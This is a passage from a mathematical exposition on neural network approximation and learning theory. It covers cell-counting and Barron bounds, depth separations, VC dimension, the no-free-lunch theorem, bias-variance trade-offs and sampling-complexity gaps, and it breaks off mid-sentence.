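### Counting cells

The simplest further assumption is a bound on the slope, so that when every input changes by at most $h$, $f$ changes by at most $h$. We can divide the cube $[0,1]^d$ into cells, ten per axis, and store the value of $f$ at the centre of each cell in a table. Every point is within 0.05 of a centre in each coordinate, so the table's error is at most 0.05. The table needs 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and $10^{10}$ for ten, which takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes per value. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so even two cells per axis would make $2^{784}$ cells, about $10^{236}$.

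The NYU Tandon lecture notes *Universal approximators* (2022) turn this table into a network with two hidden layers of step units. The first layer detects which interval each input lies in. The second has one unit per cell, which switches on when all $d$ inputs lie in that cell's intervals. The unit's output weight is the value stored for that cell. For ten inputs, the first layer needs about 100 units and the second ten billion. The notes add that the sizes implied by the classic density proofs are also of order $\varepsilon^{-d}$.

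### Smooth targets

Smoothness reduces the count. Suppose that all partial derivatives of $f$ up to order $s$ have size at most 1. On a cell of side $h$, a Taylor polynomial of degree $s-1$ then has an error of order $h^s$. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ allows cells of side $\varepsilon^{1/s}$, of which the cube holds

$$\big(\varepsilon^{-1/s}\big)^{d}=\varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

This is the standard order for functions with $s$ derivatives. It omits the number of coefficients in each cell's polynomial, which also grows with $d$ and $s$. With ten inputs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rough figures are:

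| Derivatives $s$ | Cells | Coefficients per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{10}$ | 1 | $10^{10}$ |
| 2 | $10^{5}$ | 11 | $1.1\times10^{6}$ |
| 5 | $100$ | 1,001 | $10^{5}$ |
| 10 | $10$ | 92,378 | $9\times10^{5}$ |

Hrushikesh Mhaskar showed in 1996 that one hidden layer achieves this order with a smooth activation such as the logistic function, and Pinkus gives the proof. Polynomials of degree $k$ approximate $f$ with an error of order $k^{-s}$. The difference quotients described earlier let about $k^d$ units reproduce any polynomial of that degree, so $N$ units give an error of order $N^{-s/d}$. Since polynomials with the same number of coefficients do just as well, Pinkus wondered whether the network model was worth using, at least with a single hidden layer. Dmitry Yarotsky obtained nearly the same order for deep ReLU networks in 2017, with $\varepsilon^{-d/s}\log(1/\varepsilon)$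 parameters. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a post on the approximation literature, notes that depth alone does not remove the exponential dependence on $d$.

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that no method can beat this order if its parameters depend continuously on the target. Suppose a method uses $W$ parameters, and the cube is cut into $m^d$ cells, just more than $W$. Each cell contains a smooth bump whose height is a small constant times $m^{-s}$, low enough to respect the bound on the derivatives. The sums of these bumps with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, at least one of which is $1$ or $-1$, form a closed surface of dimension at least $W$. By a theorem of Karol Borsuk, any continuous map from this surface to $W$ numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points $f$ and $-f$. The method then returns the same approximation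 for both, so it misses one of them by at least the height of a bump, which is of order $W^{-s/d}$.

A method whose parameters jump as the target varies can escape this argument, but one hidden layer limits how much it can gain. Vitaly Maiorov showed that sums of $N$ arbitrary functions, each varying along one direction, have an average error of order $N^{-s/(d-1)}$ for some functions with $s$ derivatives, and Maiorov, Ron Meir and Joel Ratsaby showed that such functions are typical of the class. Maiorov and Meir also proved that, for the logistic function and piecewise polynomial activations, the worst-case error is at least of order $(N\log N)^{-s/d}$, whether or not the weights vary continuously. With these activations and one hidden layer, the exponent $d/s$ is therefore unavoidable for this class of targets.

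### Barron's theorem

Andrew Barron took a different approach and looked for a class of targets that suits networks. Write $f$ as a mixture of waves,

$$f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega,\qquad C=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

The vector $\omega$ gives the direction and frequency of a wave and $|\hat f(\omega)|$ its strength. The constant $C$ is the total strength of the waves weighted by their frequency, so it is large for functions that oscillate a lot. For any sigmoidal activation, any $N$ and any probability distribution $\mu$ on the ball $B_r$ of radius $r$, Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that some network $f_N$ with one hidden layer of $N$ units satisfies

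$$\int_{B_r}\big(f(x)-f_N(x)\big)^2\,\mu(dx)\le\frac{(2rC)^2}{N}.$$

The exponent of $N$ does not depend on $d$. The error here is averaged over inputs, which is a weaker standard than the uniform norm.

The proof is a sampling argument. Pick a wave at random, with probability proportional to $|\omega||\hat f(\omega)|$, and multiply it by $C/|\omega|$ to compensate. The average of these rescaled waves, each shifted to be zero at $x=0$, is $f(x)-f(0)$. Each rescaled wave varies in a single direction with slope at most $C$, so a staircase of steps can follow it across the ball, and the heights of the steps add up to at most $2rC$. This makes $f-f(0)$ an average of single steps of height $2rC$ or $-2rC$. Draw $N$ of these steps at random and take their mean. At each $x$, the mean has expected value $f(x)-f(0)$ and variance at most $(2rC)^2/N$. At least one draw has a mean squared error over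 the ball no larger than the average across draws, and steep sigmoids can approximate its steps. The dimension doesn't appear in the bound for the same reason that the precision of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Barron also proved that if one fixes $N$ functions in advance and tunes only their output weights, the squared error cannot fall faster than order $N^{-2/d}$ for all functions with a given bound on $C$. There are exponentially many independent waves of the same frequency in different directions, and a fixed list misses most of them. With ten inputs, using ten times as many adjustable units cuts Barron's bound tenfold, while fixed functions may need 100,000 times as many for the same reduction.

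The dimension can still enter through $C$. For the Gaussian bump $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, $C$ is at most $\sqrt d$, so with 100 inputs and $r=1$ a network of 40,000 units has a squared error of at most 0.01. Products of oscillating factors behave much worse. Let

$$f(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}\frac{3\cos x_j-\cos 3x_j}{\sqrt8}.$$

Each factor stays between $-1$ and $1$, but the absolute values of its two coefficients add up to $4/\sqrt8=\sqrt2$. In the expanded product, the absolute values of all the coefficients add up to $2^{d/2}$, and every wave has frequency at least $\sqrt d$, so $C\ge\sqrt d\,2^{d/2}$. With 20 inputs, $C$ is at least about 4,600, and for $r=1$ the bound guarantees a squared error of 0.01 only with more than eight billion units. This is an upper bound on the error, so a smaller network may be enough. Barron points out that one can also change $f$ outside the ball to lower $C$.

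How $C$ grows with the number of inputs $d$ depends on the target. Barron gave many examples in which it is only of order $\sqrt d$ or $d$, but warned that it can often be exponentially large. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* describes the growth as exponential, and NYU Tandon's notes present the theorem as an escape from the curse of dimensionality. Both descriptions are too general. Ordinary smoothness makes $C$ finite if $f$ has more than $1+d/2$ derivatives, which means at least 52 for 100 inputs. With $s$ derivatives, the general rate is $N^{-s/d}$. When $s$ is near $d/2$, this is already close to $N^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the square root of Barron's bound falls. The bound thus seems free of the dimension partly because its assumption gets stronger as the dimension grows. Pinkus called the early talk of having defeated the curse "unfortunate".

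### Depth

Some targets need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. The best-known example is Matus Telgarsky's and has a single input. The triangle function

$$\Delta(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of $[0,1]$ and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it to its own output doubles the number of teeth, because $\Delta(x)$ runs through the whole interval once on the way up and once on the way down. After $k$ applications the graph is a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces, and the network has $k$ layers of two units.

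A single hidden layer of $N$ ReLU units has at most $N+1$ straight pieces. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at $2^k+1$ points, so any function that stays within less than $1/2$ of it crosses the height $1/2$ at least $2^k$ times. A straight piece crosses that height at most once, so the shallow network needs at least $2^k-1$ units. For $k=20$, the deep network has 40 units and the shallow one needs at least 1,048,575. Each layer of $w$ units multiplies the number of pieces by at most $w+1$, so a network with two hidden layers of equal width needs at least 1,023 units in each for the same $k$. Telgarsky's 2016 theorem gives similar separations between networks with many layers and networks with somewhat fewer.

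The sawtooth is an artificial target, but Yarotsky found a use for it in computing squares. Writing $\Delta^{(k)}$ for $k$ applications of $\Delta$, the function

$$x-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta^{(k)}(x)}{4^k}$$

joins the points of the parabola $x^2$ at spacing $2^{-m}$ with straight lines, and its largest error on $[0,1]$ is $4^{-(m+1)}$. Nine layers of at most three units bring the error below one millionth, while a single hidden layer needs more than 350 units. Squares give products, products give Taylor polynomials, and these give Yarotsky's bound for smooth functions.

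In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved that for each number of inputs $d$ there is a function, and a distribution of inputs, for which a network with two hidden layers needs only width polynomial in $d$ to approximate the function well, while a network with one hidden layer needs width exponential in $d$ to bring the average squared error below a fixed constant. Their function depends essentially only on the length of the input vector $x$. A network with two hidden layers can use the first to add up approximate squares of the inputs and the second to apply a function of one variable to the sum. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit is made up of waves that all point along one line. An oscillating function of $|x|$ contains waves that point in every direction, and in high dimension it takes exponentially many lines to cover a fair share of the directions.

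The theorems of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir concern only network size and don't show whether training would find the small deep network. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues that the target functions in such theorems are each too special to represent realistic data, though many share a structure of sequential steps.

### Large weights and precise weights

The staircase constructions need steep units and therefore large weights. In Barron's case, only moderately large weights are needed. With logistic units, input weights that grow a little faster than $\sqrt N$ preserve the rate, and the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most $2rC$.

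Ordinary ReLU networks can also save parameters by storing data in the digits of a weight, as the lookup network with one huge integer does. Suppose a weight has the binary expansion $0.b_1b_2b_3\dots b_m$. Twice the weight is at least 1 exactly when $b_1=1$, so a steep ramp made of two ReLU units can extract $b_1$. Subtracting $b_1$ from twice the weight leaves $0.b_2b_3\dots b_m$, and later layers repeat the step, so a network with about $m$ layers can read $m$ labels from one weight. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, say this technique was used to show that deep networks can beat every linear method of approximation. For functions of bounded slope, it reduces the number of parameters from order $\varepsilon^{-d}$ to order $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$. The weights in such a network do not vary continuously with the target, so the bound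 of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli does not apply.

The savings disappear once one counts bits. A network of fixed architecture with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each can be in at most $2^{Wb}$ different states, and $n$ different inputs have $2^n$ possible yes/no labelings. Fitting all of them therefore requires

$$Wb\ge n.$$

A network with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each cannot fit every binary labeling of $n$ examples if $W < n/b$. Just below this limit, at $Wb = n-20$, it can fit at most one labeling in a million. The 60,000 training images of MNIST have ten possible labels each, so there are $10^{60{,}000}$ labelings, and specifying one takes about 199,000 bits. At 32 bits per parameter, a network therefore needs at least 6,229 parameters to be able to fit every labeling.

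The same count extends Cheng and colleagues' limit on storage from functions of bounded slope to smoother ones. Giving each of the $m^d$ bumps from the earlier argument a plus or a minus sign produces $2^{m^d}$ functions. Any two of them differ somewhere by twice the height of a bump, so approximating them all more closely than that height takes a different network for each. A network with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each that can reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ for every function with $s$ bounded derivatives must therefore satisfy $Wb\ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ for some constant $c>0$. This holds at every depth, for every activation and for every way of choosing the weights. With ten inputs, bounded slope and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the digit-reading network has roughly $10^5$ parameters of $10^5$ bits each, and the product is ten billion, the same figure as for the grid.

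### Circuits

All these bounds apply to whole classes of targets, and a class contains easy functions as well as hard ones. Kratsios and colleagues illustrate this with $\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$ and a typical path of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Each changes by at most roughly the square root of the distance moved, so the two are about equally rough by the usual measure, and the classical bounds give order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ units for both. But $\sqrt x$ only rises from 0 to 1, so a step function with about $1/\varepsilon$ steps of unequal width is enough to approximate it. The Brownian path can't be approximated with so few steps.

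They measure difficulty by the size of a circuit instead. A circuit is a finite sequence of elementary operations, or gates, such as addition, multiplication, taking a maximum or taking a root, each applied to inputs or earlier results. They prove that if a circuit computes $f$ on $[-1,1]^d$ to accuracy $\varepsilon$, then some network computes $f$ to accuracy $2\varepsilon$, and they bound the network's depth, width and number of parameters in terms of the circuit. The proof replaces each gate with a small block of units and keeps the connections between gates. For circuits of additions and multiplications, the depth grows only by a constant factor if the number of inputs per gate is fixed. Other gates require a larger network, because the blocks only approximate them and errors can grow from layer to layer. The theorem covers many architectures, including transformers, but excludes the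 wildly oscillating activations that make parameter counts meaningless.

The main example from Kratsios and colleagues is computing the length of the shortest route between two points in a network of $k$ points from the distances between all pairs. For $k=10$ this function has 45 inputs, and a bound that relies only on its limited slope gives about $\varepsilon^{-45/2}$ parameters, or $10^{45}$ for an accuracy of $\varepsilon=0.01$. A standard algorithm computes the same function with 576 additions and 576 minima. Each minimum takes a single ReLU unit, since $\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, plus units that pass values forward, so a modest ReLU network computes the function exactly. Smooth activations can only approximate a minimum, and for these Kratsios and colleagues prove a bound that grows as about $k^4$ and, for fixed $k$, roughly as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

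The theorem guarantees a small network only for targets with a small circuit, and it counts real-valued parameters but ignores their precision. Most functions have no small circuit. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* notes that specifying an arbitrary yes/no function of $d$ binary inputs takes $2^d$ bits. Writing down a circuit of $G$ gates takes only about $G\log G$ bits if its constants have limited precision, so most of these functions need at least about $2^d/d$ gates.

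## How much data a dense class needs

Specifying an arbitrary yes/no function of $d$ binary inputs takes $2^d$ bits, and each yes/no label gives at most one bit of information about the function. A learner therefore needs the labels of all $2^d$ inputs to identify it. A smaller sample can be enough only if most of the functions are ruled out beforehand, and a dense model class rules out none of them.

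### Every pattern of labels

Take $n$ distinct points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in a bounded, closed region and give each a label $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Let $r$ be half the smallest distance between two of the points. The continuous function

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\max\big(0,\,1-|x-x_i|/r\big)$$

has a cone of height $1$ or $-1$ over each point, and since the cones do not overlap, $g(x_i)=s_i$. A dense class contains a function $h$ that stays within $1/2$ of $g$ everywhere. Then $h(x_i)$ is positive wherever the label is $+1$ and negative wherever it is $-1$, so the sign of $h$ reproduces all the labels. The points and labels were arbitrary, so a dense class has infinite VC dimension if we read the sign of its output as yes or no.

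Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, proves the slightly stronger result that for any two disjoint, closed, bounded sets and any number $a$, some member of a dense class is above $a$ on one set and below $-a$ on the other. A class with infinite VC dimension need not be dense, and the sine rule described earlier is an example.

A limit on the slope helps little when there are many input variables. The corners of the cube $[0,1]^d$ are at least 1 apart, so cones of slope 2 fit over all of them without overlapping. Functions with slope at most 2 can therefore produce every labelling of the $2^d$ corners. With 30 input variables, their VC dimension is above one billion.

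### The no-free-lunch theorem

A class of yes/no functions is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a learner and a sample size that work for every distribution, meaning that the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best error in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. No class with infinite VC dimension is PAC learnable. A dense class has infinite VC dimension when we read its outputs as yes or no, so it is not PAC learnable.

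This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) state with explicit constants in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs, and let an algorithm's error be its probability of mislabelling a new input. If the sample size $n$ is smaller than $|X|/2$, then for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on $X$, with labels that some function $f$ predicts perfectly, for which the error is at least $1/8$ with probability at least $1/7$ over the draw of the sample.

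The proof uses $2n$ equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin toss. The learner sees at most $n$ of them, so a new input is unseen with probability at least $1/2$, and any guess on an unseen input is wrong with probability $1/2$. The error averaged over tosses and samples is therefore at least $1/4$, so some fixed labelling has an expected error of at least $1/4$. Let $p$ be the probability that the error on this labelling reaches $1/8$. The expected error is at most $p+(1-p)/8$, so $p+(1-p)/8\ge1/4$, which gives $p\ge1/7$.

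The learner fails even though a dense class always contains a function that labels all $2n$ inputs correctly. In an infinite region, $n<|X|/2$ holds for every $n$. Spreading the distribution over $kn$ inputs instead of $2n$ raises the expected error to at least $\frac12-\frac1{2k}$, so for any sample size, some distribution leaves the learner hardly better than random guessing. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof of the version with $1/7$ and $1/8$.

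### Ten binary inputs

Ten binary variables give 1,024 possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ yes/no functions of those inputs. Networks with one hidden layer of step units and unlimited width can represent all of these functions. After a learner has seen the correct labels of 100 different inputs, $2^{924}$ of the functions, or about $10^{278}$, still agree with every label.

For any unseen input, these functions form pairs that differ only at that input, so exactly half of them agree with the learner's guess there. Every learner therefore has an accuracy of one half on the unseen inputs when averaged over all $2^{924}$ functions, and a deep network does no better than a rule that always answers "yes". Few functions give an accuracy far from this average. They all produce the same 100 labels, so the learner makes the same 924 guesses for each, and more than 60% of these guesses are correct for fewer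 than one function in a billion.

This average weights every function equally, which is a strong assumption and describes most real problems poorly. Suppose the label depends on at most one of the ten bits, and the learner knows this. Only 22 functions remain: two constants, the ten bits and their ten negations. A function with an error of $1/8$ or more agrees with $n$ random examples with probability at most $(7/8)^n$. With 38 examples, the probability that at least one of the 22 functions has an error this large and still fits every example is below $1/7$, whatever the distribution of inputs. If the label can be any function of the ten bits, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can match this guarantee with fewer than 512 examples.

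Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that every learner needs prior knowledge about its task, and they treat choosing a model class as one way to express it. In the example, the restriction to one bit expresses such knowledge, while choosing a class because it is dense expresses almost none.

### Letting the class grow with the sample

Density does lead to consistency if the learner starts by fitting a small part of the class and enlarges that part as more data arrive. Ulf Grenander developed this approach, called the method of sieves. Halbert White, who had worked on the 1989 theorem on squashing functions, proved in 1990 that the method makes networks with one hidden layer consistent.

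Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, outline the argument. Let $F_N$ be the networks with $N$ units, $f_F$ the best of them, and $f_n$ the one with the smallest loss on $n$ examples. For any fixed function, the law of large numbers brings the sample loss $R_n$ close to the true loss $R$. That is not enough for $f_n$, because the learner picked it for its small loss on this very sample. The proof therefore needs a bound on the largest gap over the whole class,

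$$\Delta=\sup_{f\in F_N}|R_n(f)-R(f)| ,$$

which gives

$$R(f_n)\le R_n(f_n)+\Delta\le R_n(f_F)+\Delta\le R(f_F)+2\Delta .$$

The estimation error is thus at most $2\Delta$. If $F_N$ has finite VC dimension, $\Delta$ tends to zero at a known rate as $n$ grows. One can then let $N$ increase with $n$, slowly enough that $\Delta$ still tends to zero. The approximation error also tends to zero, by density.

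Lookup tables with $M$ cells and a yes or no in each show what "slowly enough" means. There are $2^M$ such tables. For one table, the error rates on the sample and on the whole distribution differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens for at least one table is at most $2^{M+1}e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 100 cells and 10,000 examples, every table's gap is below 0.061 with 95% probability, so the table that fits the sample best has an error rate within about 0.12 of the lowest any table achieves. With 10,000 cells, the same bound is too large to be useful. The gap is of order $\sqrt{M/n}$, so the number of cells has to grow more slowly than the sample for the gap to shrink to zero.

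This recipe fails for the specially built activations described earlier. Networks of a fixed size with such an activation are already dense, so their VC dimension is infinite and limiting the number of units has no effect. Geman and colleagues also note that the proof concerns the true minimiser of the sample loss, which a training algorithm may not find.

Structural risk minimisation, due to Vapnik, uses the data to choose from nested classes $F_1\subset F_2\subset\cdots$. It minimises the sample loss plus a penalty that grows with $k$, the index of the class, and shrinks with the sample size $n$. In an example from Sutherland, the target is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$, and $F_k$ contains the continuous functions of slope at most $k$. If the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, the best member of $F_k$ is a ramp with mean squared error $1/(24k)$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows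 but never reaches it. The $k$ and the number of examples needed for a given error depend on the target. Some sample size is enough for each target, but no single size is enough for all targets.

Kernel machines can keep one dense class throughout and penalise individual functions instead. A kernel is *universal*, in Ingo Steinwart's term, if the weighted sums it generates are dense, as they are for Gaussian bumps. The machine minimises $R_n(f)+\lambda\|f\|^2$, where the norm $\|f\|$ is large for functions that are tall or wiggly. A support vector machine uses labels $\pm1$ and the loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$. The zero function has loss 1 and norm 0, so the minimiser satisfies $\lambda\|f\|^2\le1$, which means its norm is at most $1/\sqrt\lambda$. For a Gaussian kernel, functions with norm at most $B$ have an estimation error of order $B/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of inputs, so the estimation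 error here is of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda n}$. If $\lambda$ tends to zero while $\lambda n$ tends to infinity, the estimation error tends to zero, and so does the approximation error, because the class is dense. In the early 2000s Steinwart proved that support vector machines with universal kernels are consistent for every distribution on a bounded, closed region.

### The best width for a given sample

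None of these consistency results gives a rate. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, supplied one for targets with a finite constant $C$, the frequency-weighted strength of the target's waves in his 1993 theorem. For a network with $N$ sigmoidal units fitted to $n$ examples by least squares, the expected squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{C^2}{N}+\frac{Nd}{n}\log n .$$

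The first term is the approximation error from the 1993 theorem, and the second is the estimation error. A network with $N$ units has $N(d+2)+1$ parameters. Barron rounds each parameter to a grid fine enough that rounding doesn't materially increase the error, so the logarithm of the number of possible networks is of order $Nd\log n$. Dividing by $n$ gives the second term. The corresponding error for the lookup tables was the square root of such a ratio. Squared loss gives the ratio itself because a function close to the target has nearly the same loss as the target on most examples, so random variation in the sample is less likely to rank them wrongly.

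The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, that is, when

$$N= C\sqrt{\frac{n}{d\log n}},\qquad\text{which gives an error of order}\qquad C\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}} .$$

If the unknown constants are 1, $d=10$ and $C=10$, then with a million examples the network needs about 850 units and the bound is 0.24. With a hundred million examples, it needs about 7,400 units and the bound is 0.027. The 850-unit network has about 10,000 parameters, or one for every hundred examples.

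Barron's bound on the squared error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ for any number of inputs, apart from a logarithmic factor. For targets with $s$ bounded derivatives, no method has a worst-case squared error that falls faster than $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. With 100 inputs and two derivatives, this rate is $n^{-1/26}$, so halving the error takes $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as much data. Halving Barron's bound takes a little over four times as much. This comparison makes networks look better than they are, because targets with $d/2$ bounded derivatives can already be learned at the rate $n^{-1/2}$.

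The number of inputs can also affect the bound through $C$. The product of 20 oscillating factors described earlier has $C\ge20\cdot2^{10}$, or 20,480 (in the 1994 paper, a wave's frequency is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates). If the unknown constants are again set to 1 and the target is left unchanged outside the cube, the bound guarantees an error of 0.01 only with more than $10^{16}$ examples.

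A learner normally does not know $C$, but Barron showed that using the data to choose the width, with a penalty on complexity, achieves the same rate. The penalty is the length of a code that describes the network's parameters, divided by $n$, so adding a unit helps only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. Like the consistency proofs, this result assumes that the learner finds the network that minimises the penalised loss.

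### Arbitrarily slow learning

Consistency alone guarantees little about error at any finite sample size. In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) proved a counterpart, for learning from data, to Bernstein's lethargy theorem. For any rule for learning yes/no labels, any best possible error $R^*$ strictly between 0 and $1/2$, and any sequence $\varepsilon_n$ that tends to zero, some distribution with that $R^*$ gives the rule an error above $R^*+\varepsilon_n$ for infinitely many sample sizes $n$.

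A distribution on the positive integers shows how this happens. Let the integer $i$ have probability

$$p_i=\frac1{\log_2(i+1)}-\frac1{\log_2(i+2)},$$

and label each integer once and for all by a coin toss. The probabilities decrease and add up to 1. After $n$ examples, a learner has seen at most $n$ different integers. The integers it has not seen are at least as likely, taken together, as all those from $n+1$ on, which have total probability $1/\log_2(n+2)$. Half of its guesses about unseen integers are wrong on average, so its average error is at least

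$$\frac{1}{2\log_2(n+2)} .$$

After a million examples the error is still at least 2.5%, and getting it below 1% takes more than $10^{15}$ examples. Memorising the labels is nevertheless a consistent method here, because every integer eventually appears in the sample. Replacing the logarithm with a function that grows more slowly makes learning even slower.

The coin-toss argument gives an average over labellings, but there is a longer proof that a single labelling can be bad for every $n$. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, conclude that no rule approaches the best possible error at a specified rate for all distributions. This holds even if the inputs are uniform on an interval and the probability of a "yes" is an infinitely differentiable function of the input, because without a limit on the size of its derivatives, the function can oscillate ever faster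 towards one end of the interval.

In the no-free-lunch theorem, the bad distribution depends on the sample size, so a learner that fails at $n=1{,}000$ may do well on the same distribution at $n=10{,}000$. The slow-rate theorems use one distribution for all $n$, as Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out. That makes them the more relevant warning for someone who has a single problem and keeps collecting data.

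Infinite VC dimension alone does not make every target slow to learn. Antos and Lugosi note that some classes with infinite VC dimension allow exponentially fast learning of each fixed target. Polynomials with rational coefficients are an example, and they are dense. Put them in a list and always answer with the sign of the first polynomial that fits all the data. If the target is the sign of the $k$-th polynomial, only the $k-1$ earlier ones can cause errors. An earlier polynomial that disagrees with the target on a fraction $e$ of inputs survives $n$ examples with probability $(1-e)^n$, so the expected error falls exponentially. The catch is that $k$ may be astronomically large and $e$ tiny, so the exponential decline may start only after an impractical number of examples. (The argument also needs noise-free labels from a target on the list.)

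### Bias and variance

Geman and colleagues took these statistical results to the neural network researchers of the early 1990s and argued that their hopes for learning from scratch were unrealistic. Let $f(x;D)$ be the prediction at $x$ after training on the sample $D$, and let $f^*(x)$ be the average of $y$ at that $x$, which is the target for squared loss. Averaging over samples of a fixed size gives

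$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x;D)-f^*(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_D f(x;D)-f^*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x;D)-\mathbb{E}_D f(x;D))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Bias measures how far the average prediction is from the target, and variance measures how much the prediction changes from sample to sample. A learner that ignores the data has no variance but usually a large bias, while one that passes through every noisy point has little bias near the points but a large variance. Bias and variance resemble approximation and estimation error, but they describe the output of a whole learning method, including the effects of training.

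In their artificial task, a sine curve divides a rectangle into two classes, and the learner gets 50 random points from each. They trained on 100 such samples, drawn independently, and measured bias and variance directly. When the classes did not overlap, the best network had 15 hidden units, the largest number they report, and the best nearest-neighbour rules averaged over two or three neighbours. They then blurred the boundary by moving each point randomly by up to one unit before assigning its class. On this version, the best network had a single hidden unit, and the best nearest-neighbour rules used eight or nine neighbours. With five hidden units, the variance was about 0.13 and the bias about 0.05, so most of the error came from which 100 points the network happened to see. The five-unit network was thus too small for the first version and too large for the second, although the amount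 of data was the same.

The other data set consisted of 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, stored as 16-by-16 black-and-white images. To make the task harder, Geman and colleagues flipped each pixel with probability 0.2. They trained on samples of 200 digits and tested on 600 others. The lowest total error of any network corresponded to roughly 40% of digits misclassified. Even with only four hidden units, the test error rose after about 100 training steps, while the fit to the training digits kept improving. Bias fell and variance rose with the number of hidden units, though variance dipped again for the largest networks, which they attributed to incomplete training.

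Geman and colleagues argued that consistency does not remove this trade-off, because it allows bias and variance to vanish together only as the sample grows to infinity. Any finite sample still requires a compromise. Nearest-neighbour rules are also consistent, so consistency is no reason to prefer networks. For a hard perceptual task, such as reading any legible character in any handwriting on any material, they thought that a sufficiently large training set "exists only in theory". Training examples would never cover the space of possible images, so the learner would have to extrapolate, and a general-purpose method extrapolates more or less arbitrarily.

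They did not object to flexible methods as such. A neural network for judging loan applications had about 20 input variables and many thousands of past loans to learn from. General Motors had cut the scrap rate in a casting process by over 75% with decision trees, using 470 examples of 80 variables. They thought the trees worked because the engineers only needed to find some region of settings with good results, not predict the outcome everywhere.

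For harder tasks they proposed building in the right biases. On the clean digit images, they stopped measuring the distance between two images by the number of pixels that differ, and instead measured how much one image has to bend to match the other. Shifting a digit sideways adds nothing to this new distance. With the pixel count, the nearest-neighbour rule did about as well as the best neural network, and with the new distance it did significantly better on the same data. The new distance built in knowledge about handwriting that the neural network and the pixel-count rule would have had to learn from examples.

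From this they predicted that a machine could hardly learn a complex task unless its designers built "carefully designed biases" into it. The trade-off they measured is real, but they used samples of 100 and 200 examples and networks with at most 24 hidden units, so it is weak evidence about much larger samples. For isolated digits, at least, a large sample was enough, and the ordinary networks that Ni and colleagues trained on MNIST's 60,000 images reached 98.6% accuracy. Researchers still dispute whether large data sets have replaced built-in bias on harder tasks.

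## Fast approximation without fast learning from samples

Density guarantees no approximation rate, so suppose we also know that small networks approximate the target well and that the error falls quickly as the networks grow. This assumption is much stronger than density, but it still does not guarantee fast learning from samples, even with noiseless data and unlimited computing time.

### Counting weights and counting samples

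For $a>0$, let $U_a$ be the set of functions $f$ from $[0,1]^d$ to $[-1,1]$ such that, for every $n$, some ReLU network with at most $n$ non-zero weights approximates $f$ to within $n^{-a}$ in the uniform norm. Biases count as weights, and there are limits on the networks' depth and on the size of each weight. If $a=2$, using ten times as many weights reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of 100.

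A learner knows $f$ only through samples. It picks $N$ points, perhaps at random, receives the exact values of $f$ there, and may return any function. Let $b$ be the largest exponent for which some algorithm of this kind keeps the error below a constant times $N^{-b}$ for every $f$ in $U_a$. Training a network by gradient descent is one such algorithm, so its guaranteed rate cannot exceed $b$. One might hope that $b=a$, since $n$ exact samples give $n$ equations for the $n$ unknown weights of a network.

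Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, proved that this hope fails. Take networks with $L\ge3$ layers, counting the output layer, and weights below a fixed bound. The best rate in the uniform norm is then exactly

$$b=\frac1d\cdot\frac{a}{a+\lfloor L/2\rfloor},$$

where $\lfloor L/2\rfloor$ is $L/2$ rounded down. However large $a$ is, $b$ stays below $1/d$. With eight inputs, three layers and $a=2$, cutting the error tenfold takes about three times as many weights but $10^{12}$ times as many samples.

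Depth makes this worse. With ten layers the last figure rises to $10^{28}$, and with unlimited depth $b=0$, so no power of $N$ is guaranteed. Depth helps a small network represent more functions, but each extra function is another candidate that the learner has to rule out using the samples.

### A spike between the samples

The proof rests on the fact that a small network can produce a very narrow spike. Three ReLU units make a tent,

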